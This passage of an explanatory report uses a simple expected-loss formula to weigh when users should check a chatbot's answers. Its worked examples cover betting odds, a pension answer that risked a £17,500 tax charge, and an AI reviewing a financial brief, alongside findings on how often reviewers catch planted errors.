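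None of these sources separates numbers from other claims, so how often people check a chatbot's figures remains unknown. A developer could find out for a single product, such as an app that converts odds, by recomputing its past replies with an ordinary program, identifying the wrong ones, and seeing which users opened the calculation steps or corrected an input before going on. This would measure overreliance in real use without planting errors.

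People who check may still miss the error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### Weighing the cost of checking

A check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. If *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *c* the chance that the check would reveal it, L the loss from acting on the error and K the cost of checking, the condition is:

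*e* × *c* × L > K

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI system that reviews a short financial brief. Each lookup takes three minutes, and an undetected error wastes ten hours (600 minutes). Checking everything takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

Non-expert users rarely know how likely an answer is to be wrong. They can instead rearrange the condition to find how likely an error must be for the check to be worthwhile, which is K / (*c* × L).

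On a £1 bet on the away win, someone misled by the 17.4% loses about 4.5p on average. Multiplying the three probabilities by their odds takes a minute, which is worth 20p to a person who values their time at £12 an hour, so the check isn't worth making even if the answer is certainly wrong. On a £500 bet, the average loss is about £23, and the check is worth making if the chance of an error is above 0.9%.

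The pension answer in Saturn's test could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. Suppose an hour with the official guidance costs £12 of the user's time and would reveal the mistake 80% of the time. The hour is worthwhile if the chance of such a mistake is greater than about 1 in 1,200. Paying an adviser £300 for the same 80% chance of finding it is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 2%. In Saturn's test, invented rules alone appeared in roughly 3.5% of all answers, although few of them would have cost anyone £17,500.

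One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported checking answers more when an error would matter more and when they were less able to spot one from their own knowledge. Other participants checked only if an answer seemed strange.

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing £17,500 as equal to a certain loss of £175. Someone who could afford to lose £175 but not £17,500 has good reason to check even when the formula suggests it isn't worth the time.
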